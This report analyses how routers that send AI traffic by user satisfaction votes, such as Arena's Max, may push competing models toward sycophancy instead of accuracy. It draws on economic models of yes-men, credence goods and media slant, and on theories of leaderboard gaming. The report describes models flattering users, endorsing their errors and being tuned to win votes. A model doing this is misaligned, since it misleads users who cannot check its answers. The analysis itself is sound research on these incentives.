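# Routing AI traffic by user satisfaction ratings: what it rewards in competing models

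## How user ratings decide which AI model answers

An AI model router receives a user's request and chooses which of several AI models will answer it. Routers exist because models differ in price, speed and ability, and few users have the time or knowledge to pick a model for each question. Some routers choose based on satisfaction ratings, which are users' judgements of earlier answers, given as a thumbs up or down, a star score or a choice between two answers. The ratings then determine which provider (a company that develops or offers a model) gets the traffic.

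A router that allocates traffic by satisfaction ratings favours whatever users rate highly. That may be accuracy, but it may also be agreement or praise, since people often rate an answer without knowing whether it is right. Any rule for allocating traffic tends to make some model traits more common, whether or not anyone intends it. This tendency is called selection pressure. It is an open question whether selection by satisfaction pushes competing models towards accurate answers or towards sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy.

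### What a router can optimise

Many routers aim at something other than satisfaction. *RouterArena* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve routers on 8,400 questions. It measured the share of correct answers, the cost, the added delay, how often each router chose the cheapest model that could answer correctly, and whether the router made the same choice when a question was reworded. It did not measure user satisfaction, and it left out open-ended creative tasks because nobody can grade them reliably.

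The routers in that test work differently. The vLLM Semantic Router sorts each request by subject and sends it to the model with the best score in that subject. Microsoft's Azure Model Router chose only among OpenAI's models at the time, as does the router inside OpenAI's GPT-5, so neither could move traffic between rival providers. Commercial services do not always state their criterion. Replit (2026), which sells a coding tool, made routing the default for its enterprise customers in August and describes the choice as "the best mode and an allowed model for each task", where "best" could be based on any of these measures.

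The clearest case of routing by satisfaction is Max, a router that the company Arena launched in early February 2026, according to TestingCatalog's *ICYMI* (2026). Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It trained Max on more than five million votes by its users.

### From a vote to a score

On Arena's website, a user types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one (a pairwise vote). The models' names appear only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast once the user knows the names do not count towards the ranking.

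A plain win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins, would mislead, because a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look strong. Arena therefore fits a Bradley-Terry score to the votes. Each model A gets a number θ_A, and the model of voting is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B)).

The predicted vote between two models depends only on the gap between their scores. If the scores are equal, each model should win half the votes, and as the gap widens, the higher-scoring model becomes more certain to win. The fitting procedure finds the scores that make the observed votes most probable. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss, as LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explained when the project stopped using the Elo system from chess. Elo updates scores after every game and gives recent games more weight. This suits chess players who improve, but most AI models stay fixed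 after release, and the new fit produced much steadier scores.

To make the numbers look familiar, Arena still reports them on the chess scale. Arena describes the step loosely as multiplying by 400 and adding 1,000. For the formula above, the factor that gives true Elo points is 400/ln 10, or about 174. On that scale a win rate p corresponds to a lead of

400 × log₁₀( p / (1 − p) ) points.

A model that wins 55% of its votes against a rival is about 35 points ahead of it.

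The fit has known weaknesses. University of Michigan researchers found that Bradley-Terry rankings were accurate only when comparisons were spread evenly across models, and could otherwise make a newer model look stronger than it is (University of Michigan, 2025). According to LMArena, Arena's ranking code now reweights the data to treat models with fewer votes fairly. Voters also have habits unrelated to the answers. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into two-model comparisons. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that users in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that had answered earlier in the chat. Arena added a term to the formula for each bias. Such corrections work for biases that someone has noticed and can label, but flattery is harder to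 label than an answer's position.

### From a score to a choice of model

A router that sends every request to the model with the highest overall score ignores differences between prompts, because that score averages over poems, tax questions and computer code. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, a method from the group behind Arena, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead gave each model a separate score for each prompt. They took a small language model and replaced the part that produces text with a layer that outputs one Bradley-Terry number per candidate model. They trained it on up to 1.5 million of Arena's votes, covering 130 models. Given a new prompt z, it returns scores θ(z) for all the candidates without any of them having to answer first. These scores replace θ in the formula for the chance of winning, which is otherwise unchanged.

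The prompt seems to make a large difference. The ordinary leaderboard predicted 41,507 votes held back from training better than a coin toss would, and the method improved on the leaderboard's predictions by several times that margin.

With no limit on cost, the router always picks the table's top model for that prompt. With a limit on average cost, it solves a small optimisation problem and may pick at random among several models, in proportions that keep within the budget. Frick and colleagues proved that the router with the best win rate also ranks highest on the leaderboard, provided the Bradley-Terry formula holds. A router of this design therefore aims only to win votes, subject to any limit on cost.

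A trial on Arena's own users ran for about a week in January 2025. The best router scored 1389, against 1364 for the strongest single model in its pool. One version sent 31% of mathematics prompts and 2% of creative writing prompts to OpenAI's reasoning model o1. It sent 14% and 37%, respectively, to Google's Gemini-exp-1206. RouteLLM, an earlier router with some of the same authors, also learned from preference votes, but it chooses only between one strong model and one weak one.

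Max applies the same general idea in a live service. At launch, Arena reported that Max's base version ranked first on the text leaderboard with a score of 1500. A second version, which also takes delay into account, scored 1495 and began its answers more than 16 seconds sooner than the next-best model. Arena made this version the default for one-model chats. A five-point lead corresponds to winning 50.7% of votes instead of 50%, so Arena gave up very little user satisfaction for the speed.

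Max concentrates its traffic more for some tasks than for others. Arena reports that Max sent 62% of prompts containing images to a single OpenAI model, and that sending the other 38% elsewhere added 12 points to its score. Max also relied on a few models for web search, but used a diverse set for plain text. A provider can therefore receive most of the traffic for one kind of task and very little for another.

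### How a small lead takes all the traffic

Suppose two models are equally good, except that one flatters. On 30% of prompts, say those where people ask for an opinion on their own work or plans, the flatterer wins 55% of the votes. On the other 70%, they split the votes evenly. The flatterer's overall win rate is 0.3 × 55% + 0.7 × 50% = 51.5%, a lead of about 10 Elo points.

A ten-point gain can move a model several places near the top of the leaderboard. On 22 November 2026, the top ten models on the text leaderboard of Arena (2026), which covered 427 models and 9.24 million votes, scored 1527, 1520, 1512, 1512, 1507, 1504, 1503, 1502, 1502 and 1501. If flattery worked equally well against every rival, ten extra points would move the second model to first, or the tenth to fifth. In the software and IT category, the leader was one point ahead (Arena, 2026).

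| Lead in points | Predicted share of votes | Where such a lead occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.1% | First over second, software and IT prompts |
| 7 | 51.0% | First over second, all text prompts |
| 10 | 51.5% | The flattering model in the example |
| 26 | 53.7% | First over tenth, all text prompts |
| 35 | 55.0% | The flattering model, on the prompts where flattery helps |

If a router split traffic in proportion to votes, the flattering model would get 51.5% of the requests. A router that always picks the model with the higher score sends it every request, and would do so even if it led by only one point. This makes the reward for a small gain in approval disproportionately large.

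*Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (杨, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took first place in late September 2026 with 1509 points, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon overtook it four days later with 1525. The 16-point gap implies that users would prefer Gemini 4 Argon in about 52 votes out of 100. A router that sent every request to the model ranked first overall would have switched all its traffic from Anthropic to Google.

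Noise is one of two things that weaken this effect. The leader's score of 1527 had a margin of ±10 on only 4,255 votes in late November, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of Arena's tables. The effect of flattery in the example is therefore no larger than the uncertainty about which model is first. Arena publishes a range of possible ranks beside each score for this reason. A router that ignores the range will sometimes reward luck, which weakens the pressure towards both flattery and accuracy. A steady advantage still counts over time, though, because luck favours different models from one table to the next.

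A flattering model may also lose votes on other prompts. If it were slightly worse at everything else, it would lose its overall lead once its win rate on the remaining 70% of prompts fell below about 47.9%. An overall score therefore penalises flattery that comes with weaker answers. A router that scores each prompt separately removes this penalty, because it can send the flattering model only the 30% of requests where flattery wins and give the rest to its competitor. The router has to recognise those requests from their wording, which seems feasible when a user writes "here is my poem". Scoring each prompt separately also helps accuracy where users notice it, because the router can send arithmetic to the model that gets arithmetic right.

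### What counts as sycophancy

Researchers have used the word "sycophancy" for rather different behaviours. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours by whether the answer flatters the user's position or the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or indirectly. The number in brackets is how many papers cover each kind; some papers cover several.

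| What the answer responds to | Open form | Indirect form |
|---|---|---|
| A claim that has a right answer | Contradicts a correct answer to match the user's error (44) | Carries on without correcting a false premise (11) |
| An opinion or value | Adopts or endorses the user's view (30) | Favours the view through framing or omission (16) |
| The user's abilities or character | Praises the user or the user's work (12) | Defers to the user or lowers its standards (1) |
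| The user's feelings | Endorses the feeling, warranted or not (11) | Avoids feedback that might cause discomfort (5) |

About 94% of the 106 experts the same team surveyed agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI, but they disagreed about which behaviours qualify. Most counted bending to a user's position as sycophantic, whether done openly or by selective framing. They also reliably counted open flattery and unwarranted praise, but were split on softened criticism and a deferential tone. The choice of definition can reverse a model's ranking. Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on a benchmark that tests whether models give way when a user disputes a fact, but as the least sycophantic on one that tests validation in personal advice.

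Ye and colleagues treat sycophancy as a pattern in a model's outputs and assume no intention behind it. This suits the study of routers because selection doesn't require intention either. Kindness alone isn't sycophancy in the sense used here, since a warm answer that still includes the correction is no less accurate.

### What users can check

Whether a vote rewards accuracy depends on verifiability, which is how well a user can tell, when rating, whether an answer is right. A question can have a right answer that the user can't recognize. Whether two medicines interact is a matter of fact, for example, but the person asking usually doesn't know the answer. Someone who asks for a short program can run it and see within seconds if it fails. Advice on a contract may not be tested for years, if ever, but the user votes right after reading it.

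User ratings are less reliable when the user is mistaken than when the user simply doesn't know the answer. To a user who is sure of a wrong date, a model that repeats it looks more accurate than one that corrects it. Users also have trouble noticing omissions, such as a missing warning, because nothing in the answer shows that something was left out. A pairwise vote can help more than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating because the other answer may include the warning, but the user still has to decide which answer to believe.

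Decent evidence suggests that users vote for correct answers when errors are easy to see. Frick and colleagues used their vote predictor to estimate how often several OpenAI models would beat an older version of GPT-4o. On arithmetic, the predicted win rate was 68.8% for o1-mini, a small reasoning model, and only 44.5% for ChatGPT-4o, a conversational model. On suspenseful horror stories, it was 46.9% for o1-mini and 62.4% for ChatGPT-4o. The largest version of their router also beat every individual model in its pool on LiveBench, a set of 1,000 questions with objectively right answers. Arena likewise reported that Max matched the top models on standard benchmarks without being specially tuned for them.

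A router can therefore learn from approval and still find the more accurate model. But these tests contain only questions whose answers can be graded, so they cannot show what the router favours when a user asks whether to confront a colleague or whether a business plan is sound. Flattering answers are least likely to be caught on requests like these.

### Two routes to more agreeable answers

A satisfaction router could make the answers people receive more sycophantic in two ways. First, it could pick the more agreeable of the models that already exist. This effect starts on the day the router does and doesn't require providers to change anything, but the answers can become no more flattering than those of the most flattering model in the pool.

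Providers could also change their models in order to be picked, which is slower but has no such limit. They already test unreleased models on Arena under code names. According to LMArena, its users' preferences "have already changed how models are trained" and which models companies release. Providers learn from the votes which phrasing people find more helpful and "what tone feels more human", and they receive a share of the data. A company that tries several variants and releases the one with the most votes will select for flattery if flattery wins votes, even if nobody there wants it. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) shows that Arena has also ranked models by factual accuracy since July 2026, which gives providers a second target.

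All of this concerns a leaderboard, which brings a provider publicity, whereas a router also brings customers. Nobody appears to have measured how such a router changes what competing providers build, so extending the leaderboard findings to routers is an inference, and it holds only if the traffic is worth enough to influence training. Other criteria currently determine where much of the traffic goes. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* count the tokens (fragments of text) that models process for developers using its service. In early December 2026, a low-cost DeepSeek model led with 77.8 trillion tokens in a week. Of the top ten models in Arena's text table, only Claude Opus 5.5 was among OpenRouter's ten most used, with 9.8 trillion.

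## Economic theory: when a seller paid in approval will flatter

Economists have long studied workers and sellers whose income depends on the approval of someone who can't fully judge their work. The economists' models concern teachers, repair shops, office staff and newspapers, so applying them to AI providers is an inference. The models are useful here because each includes the conditions under which flattery benefits the worker or seller.

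### Effort follows measurement

If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, teachers may neglect whatever the test misses. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) generalized this worry in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In their model, a worker divides attention between several tasks, and the employer pays a fixed sum plus a bonus for measured output. Attention given to one task makes it harder to attend to the others. Without any bonus, the worker will still put in some time and is happy to divide it as the employer asks.

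In one of their examples, a homeowner hires a contractor and can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the contractor's attention to detail. A job done with no attention to detail is worthless. If the homeowner offers any bonus for punctuality, however small, the contractor will spend all their time on finishing punctually, because attention to detail earns nothing extra. The homeowner therefore does best to pay a flat fee with no bonus, since the contractor then follows instructions and the homeowner gets some of both.

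That result is extreme because the two tasks are perfect substitutes for the contractor. In the more general case, and leaving aside errors of measurement, the best bonus for a unit of effort on the measured task is

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. The fraction is the amount of unmeasured effort the worker drops for each extra unit of measured effort. If work on one task helps with the other, the fraction can be negative, and then the employer should pay more than B₁.

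For a satisfaction router, the measured task is whatever users notice, the unmeasured task is accuracy they can't check, and the bonus is traffic. The comparison holds if pleasing users takes training data or engineers' time away from getting answers right. In that case, a router that always picks the top-rated model gives a very strong bonus where Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend a weak one. They also found that an employer with two workers should give one the easily measured tasks and a stronger bonus, and give the other the remaining tasks. By analogy, a router could allocate programming questions by rating and medical questions in some other way.

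### When the buyer never finds out

A shopper can judge the colour of a shirt before paying, and a diner can judge a meal after eating it, but a patient who has lost an appendix may never know whether the operation was necessary. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, called qualities like the last one "credence" qualities, because the buyer has to take them on trust. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* gives the example of a garage that replaces sound brake shoes. The car then brakes as well as it would if the old ones had been faulty. Bad outcomes are poor evidence too. A wisdom tooth that was healthy at the last check-up may start to hurt later, so the pain doesn't prove that the dentist missed anything.

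Darby and Karni studied markets where sellers both diagnose a problem and sell the remedy, and buyers have to pay extra to check the diagnosis. Competition doesn't eliminate fraud in such markets. Sellers keep selling unnecessary repairs until the gain from one more is smaller than the future business they expect to lose if buyers grow suspicious. There is therefore less fraud when checking is cheap or buyers return often.

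An AI provider usually has no repair to sell, so it gains nothing from a wrong answer as such. But the weak penalty for errors still applies, because a provider loses little traffic over errors that users can't detect. The penalty is weak even for a cake recipe, which users could judge by baking the cake that day, because they rate the answer as soon as they have read it.

### How a wish for the truth can reward agreement

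Flattery can be rewarded even when the boss isn't vain. Prendergast (1993) showed in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* that employees have a reason to conform to a supervisor's opinion whenever the firm relies on that supervisor's subjective judgement to reward effort. The economist Robin Hanson explains the mechanism in *Why Yes Men*, on Overcoming Bias. A boss wants to know some number and has a rough estimate of it, and an employee can work to get a better one. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can only reward the employee for coming close to the boss's own estimate. This encourages effort, because a careful estimate tends to be closer to the boss's than a careless one, but it also rewards finding out what the boss thinks.

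A hypothetical example shows how strongly pay can pull an employee toward the boss's view. Suppose the errors are independent and bell-shaped, with a variance of 1 for the employee's estimate and 4 for the boss's. The employee also gets a hint of the boss's view, which adds a variance of 5. An employee trying to be accurate would give the hint a weight of 10%, because it is a poor guide to the truth. An employee paid to match the boss would give it 50%. If the boss states the estimate outright, the employee paid to match does best by repeating it.

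Hanson objects that bosses in Prendergast's model should hide their opinions until the employee has reported, but real bosses with yes men announce theirs. He suggests that real bosses want to display dominance, or that their own superiors judge them by whether their staff agree with them. The objection is weaker for AI because users state their views as part of the question, as when someone asks a chatbot to confirm a date or check an argument. Prendergast's mechanism applies to these users if they judge answers partly against their own opinion and the chatbot can infer that opinion from the prompt.

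Prendergast concluded that firms may do best to drop incentive pay to keep their workers honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, showed that an optimally designed contract can, in principle, secure both effort and truthful reports. A thumbs up is much cruder than such a contract, so their result is more encouraging for people designing new rating schemes than for users of existing ones. Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, objected that firms that rely on yes men lose money and tend to go bankrupt. That seems right where bad advice causes visible losses that the responsible firm bears, but it is less convincing for credence goods, where customers may never trace a loss back to the advice.

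### Whether competition cures slant

Two well-known models of the news business disagree about whether competition makes newspapers more accurate. In Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), *The Market for News*, readers dislike news that conflicts with their beliefs, and they also dislike news that strays from the facts. If the facts are d and a reader believes b, the report that pleases the reader most is

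n = (φb + χd) / (φ + χ),

where φ is the strength of the taste for confirmation and χ the strength of the dislike of slant. Suppose the founder of a business believes it has an 80% chance of success and the evidence suggests 20%. If the two tastes are equally strong, the most pleasing report is 50%. If the taste for confirmation is three times as strong, it is 65%. Readers who want only information have a φ of zero, and they get the facts.

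When readers share a belief, two competing newspapers slant exactly as much as a monopolist would. Competition only drives the price down to zero, because the slant is part of what readers are paying for. As Mullainathan told Harvard Magazine in *The Market for News* (2006), "what matters is accuracy as judged by the consumer". When beliefs differ, competition makes the slant worse. A monopolist aims at the middle as long as beliefs aren't too far apart, but two rivals move away from each other to reduce price competition. If beliefs range from −1 to 1, the papers slant towards −1.5 and 1.5, beyond the beliefs of their most extreme readers.

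The polarisation result probably doesn't carry over to AI models behind a router, because it depends on newspapers that set prices and print one edition for everybody. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone (2014), in *Media Bias in the Marketplace*, a survey of such models, note that rivals that don't compete on price can end up in the same position. A chatbot also writes a separate answer for each user, so a user who reveals an opinion resembles a readership with a single shared belief, the case where competition leaves slant unchanged. This holds only if users enjoy confirmation enough to rate it higher and models can recognise what users believe.

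Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro reached a more hopeful conclusion with a 2006 model. Readers in the model want the truth and take no pleasure in having their beliefs confirmed, but they can't see how good a source is, so they judge it partly by whether its reports sound plausible. Prior beliefs "affect how you draw inferences about the quality of a news report", Gentzkow explained in Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle*. A newspaper that wants a reputation for accuracy therefore hesitates to print something true that its readers will find unlikely.

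A numerical example, again invented, shows why later feedback matters so much in this model. A reader is 80% sure that a claim is true. Half of all sources are always right, and the other half, the ordinary ones, are right 90% of the time. If every source reports honestly, the reader's estimate of the chance that a source is always right rises from 50% to 52% when the source agrees with the reader, and falls to 43% when it disagrees. An ordinary source whose evidence suggests that the claim is false has a 69% chance of being right, but it will look better if it says the claim is true. If the reader sometimes learns the truth afterwards, though, a mistake exposes the source as ordinary. The source does better by reporting honestly once the chance that the reader will learn the truth exceeds about 30%.

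Competition helps in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model because rivals reveal the truth. In the example, if each rival had an independent 15% chance of exposing an error, two rivals would expose it 28% of the time, which is not quite enough, and three would expose it 39% of the time, which is enough.

The two models give different results because they rest on different assumptions about what readers want. Mullainathan and Shleifer's readers know roughly how slanted their newspaper is and prefer it that way, so learning the truth later doesn't change which paper they buy. Gentzkow and Shapiro's readers would switch papers if they learned that theirs had slanted the news. Both kinds of demand probably exist among AI users. Someone who misremembers a date would usually rather be corrected, and someone who shares a poem may well want praise.

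A satisfaction router blocks much of the remedy even for users who want the truth. It shows only one answer, so the user never sees a rival's correction. An error that the user discovers a week later doesn't affect the rating unless the user can change it. Pairwise voting shows two answers, and Mullainathan and Shleifer found that someone who reads two newspapers with opposite slants can recover the facts that each leaves out. But two AI models that answer the same prompt are given the same opinion in it and may slant their answers the same way. If they do, a user who reads both learns no more than the less slanted answer contains.

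Competition can make sellers pander even when they want what is best for the client. In Cummins and Nyman (2002), *The Dark Side of Competitive Pressure*, an investment manager chooses one of two projects to offer a client and receives half of what the project earns. The client leans towards one project, but the manager has better information. A manager without competitors always follows that information. When two managers compete, each risks losing the client to the other by offering the project the client doesn't favor. A manager whose information is only slightly better than the client's therefore sometimes offers the client's favorite even when that information points to the other project.

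Under their formulas, if the client is 70% sure of the popular project and each manager's information is right 75% of the time, a manager whose information favours the unpopular project offers the popular one anyway 60% of the time. This lowers the share of managers' offers that turn out right from 75% to 72%. If the managers' information is right more than about 78% of the time, both can follow it without losing out. This suggests that better AI models would have less reason to pander, but only if users know how reliable the models are, as the client does in the theory.

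Cummins and Nyman (2013) found a similar effect among employees who compete for rank, and found that individual pay contracts reduce it. Models judged by pairwise vote also compete for rank, whereas a star rating scores each answer separately. In *Pandering to Persuade*, Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013) showed that when a client has a moderately attractive alternative to following the advice, an adviser may recommend the option that looks better, leaving both worse off. Router users usually have such an alternative because they can ask another model.

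Competition does work against slant that comes from the seller. Gentzkow and colleagues show that if readers want unbiased news and a newspaper's owner wants to push a political view, a rival can win the whole audience by being slightly less biased. Papers keep reducing their bias this way until none is left. By the same logic, a router could penalize a provider for using its model to promote its own products, as long as users noticed.

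Gentzkow and colleagues also give a reason why people might prefer a milder answer without wanting flattery. Rational readers never want a source to falsify facts, but they may want it to consider their leanings when selecting which facts to report. For example, someone inclined to accept a job might sensibly prefer an adviser who warns them only about serious problems.

### A small model of the provider's choice

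The following model is an illustration, and its numbers are assumptions rather than estimates. A provider has one unit of effort to divide between accuracy, a, and flattery, f, so that a + f = 1. Its average rating is

R = v√a + s√f,

where v is verifiability and s is the users' taste for flattery. The square roots mean that the first bit of effort on either one does more for the rating than the last.

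The provider gets the highest rating when moving a little effort from one use to the other no longer helps. That happens when v/√a = s/√f, which gives

a = v² / (v² + s²).

Because v and s are squared, modest changes in verifiability shift a lot of effort between accuracy and flattery. If users' liking for flattery (s) stays at 0.3, the best share of effort for accuracy is 90% when their ability to spot errors (v) is 0.9, 50% when v is 0.3 and 10% when v is 0.1.

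Now add a rival and a router. The router gives the provider a share of traffic equal to

1 / (1 + e^−(R − R′)/T),

where R′ is the rival's rating. This has the same shape as the Bradley-Terry formula. The temperature T sets how strongly the router reacts to a gap in ratings. As T approaches zero, the router sends everything to the leader. The table shows what happens to a provider that keeps 90% of its effort on accuracy while its rival chooses the split that earns the highest rating.

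| Verifiability v | Best share of effort for accuracy | Accurate provider's traffic, sharp routing (T = 0.1) | Accurate provider's traffic, noisy routing (T = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 39% | 48% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 22% | 44% |

A router that responds sharply to ratings also takes traffic away from flattering providers when users can check the answers. At a verifiability of 0.9, a provider that puts only 10% of its effort into accuracy gets about 2% of the traffic against a rival with the best split of effort. Sharper routing increases the advantage of whichever provider is rated higher, so making routers less sensitive would protect accurate providers on some questions and flattering ones on others.

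Competition doesn't change the best split in this model. A higher rating brings more traffic whatever the rival does, so the formula for a stays the same with one provider or many. But competition does change how much traffic a provider loses by departing from that split. A provider with no rivals keeps all the traffic even if it insists on accuracy that users can't see. At a verifiability of 0.1 under sharp routing, one rival cuts its share to 22%, compared with 50% if traffic were divided equally. Nine such rivals cut it to 3%, compared with an equal share of 10%. A provider that cares about accuracy for its own sake may be able to maintain it with no rivals but not with nine.

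The mix of questions also matters. Suppose half of all prompts have a verifiability of 0.9 and half 0.1. A provider that wants the best average rating but must use one split for both puts 74% of its effort into accuracy, so the prompts that are easy to check raise accuracy on the ones that aren't. If the provider can train its model to behave differently on each kind, it goes back to putting 90% into accuracy on the first and 10% on the second. A router that scores each prompt separately encourages providers to do this.

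The model leaves out lasting reputation. If news of errors spreads and affects later ratings, verifiability is effectively higher than it appears at the time of rating, and raising it from 0.1 to 0.3 is enough to bring accuracy back to half of the provider's effort. The model also leaves out users who stop using a service after bad advice harms them. Losing these users would discourage flattery, but a router may weaken this effect. A user who doesn't know which AI model gave the advice can't avoid it the way a patient can avoid a particular dentist. They can only leave the router, which takes some traffic from every provider behind it.

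Users also differ in their taste for flattery. If half have a taste of 0.3 and the other half have none, the average is 0.15, and the best single split at a verifiability of 0.1 puts 31% into accuracy, instead of the 10% that is best when everyone's taste is 0.3. A model that can tell the two groups apart would still flatter the users who like it.

The most doubtful assumption may be that accuracy and flattery compete for the same effort. Training a model to understand users' questions better, for example, may make its answers both warmer and more accurate. In that case Holmstrom and Milgrom's fraction is negative, and a strong reward for approval would also improve accuracy. The trade-off returns when the accurate answer is unwelcome, as when a user hopes to hear that an unsound business plan is sound.

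## Models of AI developers competing for votes and traffic

Computer scientists have recently developed theories of how AI providers compete for votes, users or traffic. These apply more directly here than theories about newspapers and garages. But most of them treat a user's choice as a sign of quality that may contain random mistakes, whereas the mistakes caused by flattery are systematic.

### Winning votes across many tasks

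Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility*, come closest to describing a satisfaction router. Their market has several tasks, such as coding and translation, and each AI model's answers have a fixed value on each task. A user or a router picks one model per task. The chance of picking model m is

p_m = e^(v_m/β) / Σ e^(v_k/β),

where v_m is the value of its answer, the sum runs over all the models, and β is a temperature, which makes the choice more random as it rises. This is the Bradley-Terry formula extended to more than two models. Users' welfare is the average value of the answers they end up with. Providers care only about their win rate, meaning their average chance of being the one picked.

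When there is noise, adding a weak model lowers the average value users get. If β is 1 and two models' answers are worth 2 and 0, the better model wins 88% of the time and users get 1.76 on average. Adding a second worthless model, which could be a near-copy of the first, cuts the better model's share to 79% and the average to 1.57.

Even improving a model can hurt users. In Donahue and Raghavan's example, one model is worth 5 and its rival improves from 1 to 4. The average value users get falls from about 4.9 to 4.7, because they now pick the rival 27% of the time instead of 2%. Under the formula, a small improvement to a model lowers welfare whenever the model's value is more than β below the average users already get. The same problem occurs under every rule that gives each model a share of the picks in proportion to some increasing function of its value.

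In this example of what providers will build, there are two tasks, the temperature is 1, and an existing model is worth 5 on each task. A newcomer has 12 points of value to divide between the tasks. The win rates below are Donahue and Raghavan's, and the other columns follow from their formulas.

| Newcomer's value on the two tasks | Newcomer's average win rate | Average value to users | Newcomer's average weighted win rate |
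|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 73% | 5.7 | 4.4 |
| 12 and 0 | 50% | 8.5 | 6.0 |

Users would be much better off with a specialist, since they could go to it for one task and to the old model for the other. But a provider that wants votes will spread its effort across tasks. Once a model wins nearly every vote on a task, improving it further earns almost no extra votes, however much users would gain. Donahue and Raghavan prove that a newcomer with enough total value does best by equalising its win rate across all tasks. A weak newcomer may instead specialise. With only 8 points, it wins 48% of votes by concentrating on one task and 27% by splitting evenly.

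Established rivals that make small changes also converge. When two providers compete, each gains only the votes the other loses, so the same task is most worth improving for both. Users would gain most if the two prioritized the tasks in opposite orders.

### Weighting a win by its value

Donahue and Raghavan propose rewarding providers by weighted win rate, the chance of being picked multiplied by the value of the answer. They compare it to sales revenue, which depends on price as well as market share. In the table, a provider gets a higher reward by specialising. They prove that whenever plain win rate would lead a newcomer to equalise its wins, weighted win rate leaves users better off. This result can fail for small changes by two existing providers, but only when one of them is so far behind that any improvement to its model would harm users.

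The researchers also ran simulations with scores from MT-Bench-101, a benchmark that grades models on 13 tasks. For every pair of models, weighted win rate led to changes at least as good for users as plain win rate did. The simulations used the benchmark scores as a proxy for the value of answers instead of measuring that value from votes.

A live service would have to measure user satisfaction, and Donahue and Raghavan suggest asking users for a star rating or a score out of ten. They concede that win rates became popular because people are bad at giving such numbers. Averaging over many users would help with imprecision, but it wouldn't remove the bias from flattery, which pushes ratings in one direction.

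In an invented example, an accurate answer is worth 4 and looks like a 4 to users, while a flattering answer is worth 3 but looks like a 4.5. At a temperature of 1, users pick the flattering answer 62% of the time. Under plain win rate, the flattering provider earns 1.65 times as much as the accurate one. Weighting by stars raises this to 1.85 times, since the inflated score now affects both who wins and how much a win is worth. Weighting by true value lowers it to 1.24 times, which still favours flattery because the same biased users decide who wins. The flattering provider would earn less than its rival only if its answer's true value were below about 2.4.

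Reducing the noise doesn't help here either. At a temperature near zero, every request goes to the flattering model and users get 3. At a temperature of 1, they get about 3.4, because some users pick the better answer by mistake.

### Effort that raises only the score

*Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) presents a theory in which a model's score can differ from its quality. The providers know each model's quality, but the leaderboard's organiser doesn't. The score rises with quality and with the effort a provider spends on the test itself, such as training on questions in the same format. Each provider's net benefit is a reward that depends on its rank, minus the effort it spends.

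They ask whether such a contest has a stable outcome, in which no provider could do better by changing only its own effort. Suppose two providers compete for a reward of 10 for first place and nothing for second, and the weaker model can overtake the stronger at a cost of 3. If neither spends anything, the weaker provider gains by spending 3. The stronger one then gains by spending just enough to get back in front. Both keep raising their spending until the weaker provider can't profitably retake the lead and stops spending. The stronger one no longer needs to spend to stay ahead, so it stops too, and the race starts again.

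Chen and colleagues prove that no stable outcome exists if the difference in reward between any two neighbouring ranks exceeds the cost of overtaking. Otherwise, in the only stable outcome, no developer spends anything on the test and the ranking follows hidden quality. A router that sends all traffic to the top model probably has no stable outcome, because second place gets no traffic and the leading models on Arena have very similar scores. Sharing traffic more evenly among the leading models would reduce the reward for overtaking.

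An organiser can also make overtaking harder with tune-before-test, a procedure that trains every submitted model on the same task data before testing it. This kind of training has diminishing returns, so a provider's own preparation then adds little. Chen and colleagues estimated the effect with Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Without the procedure, a provider needed only 18 extra training steps, of eight examples each, to change the ranking. When every model was first trained for 3,000 steps, a provider needed at least 384,668 extra steps. That last figure comes from extrapolating fitted curves far beyond the data, and the study used model size within one family as a proxy for hidden quality, so the size of the increase matters more than the exact number.

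An equivalent for ratings might be for an organiser to train every model on the same collection of user votes until all were about equally pleasing, and only then let people compare them. The router would have to rank these tuned copies but send users the original models, because sending them the copies would expose them to more flattery. Providers that keep their models private would also have to let an outsider train those models, which they have little reason to accept.

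A more basic problem is that Chen and colleagues assume the better of two equally prepared models gets the higher score. When users can't check the answers, two equally flattering models may get equal votes however much they differ in accuracy. Equal tuning would therefore work best on questions whose answers users can easily check, where flattery is already a smaller problem.

A cheaper version would have one AI model rewrite all the answers in the same tone before the vote. That would remove the advantage of praise and warmth, but an answer that agrees with a user's mistake would still do so after rewriting.

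### Do providers become alike?

Donahue and Raghavan let a new provider move value freely between tasks. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) instead assume that providers differ in how well they turn investment into each capability. In their model, each provider maximises its win rate minus its costs.

If all providers are equally good at everything, one stable outcome is that they build models with identical strengths. If they differ enough, they can specialise. In one example, each of two providers gets four times as much as the other from investing in one capability, and each puts all its money into the capability where it has the advantage. But in another example, two providers with very different technologies build models with nearly identical strengths, because both get most of their reward from the same heavily weighted capability.

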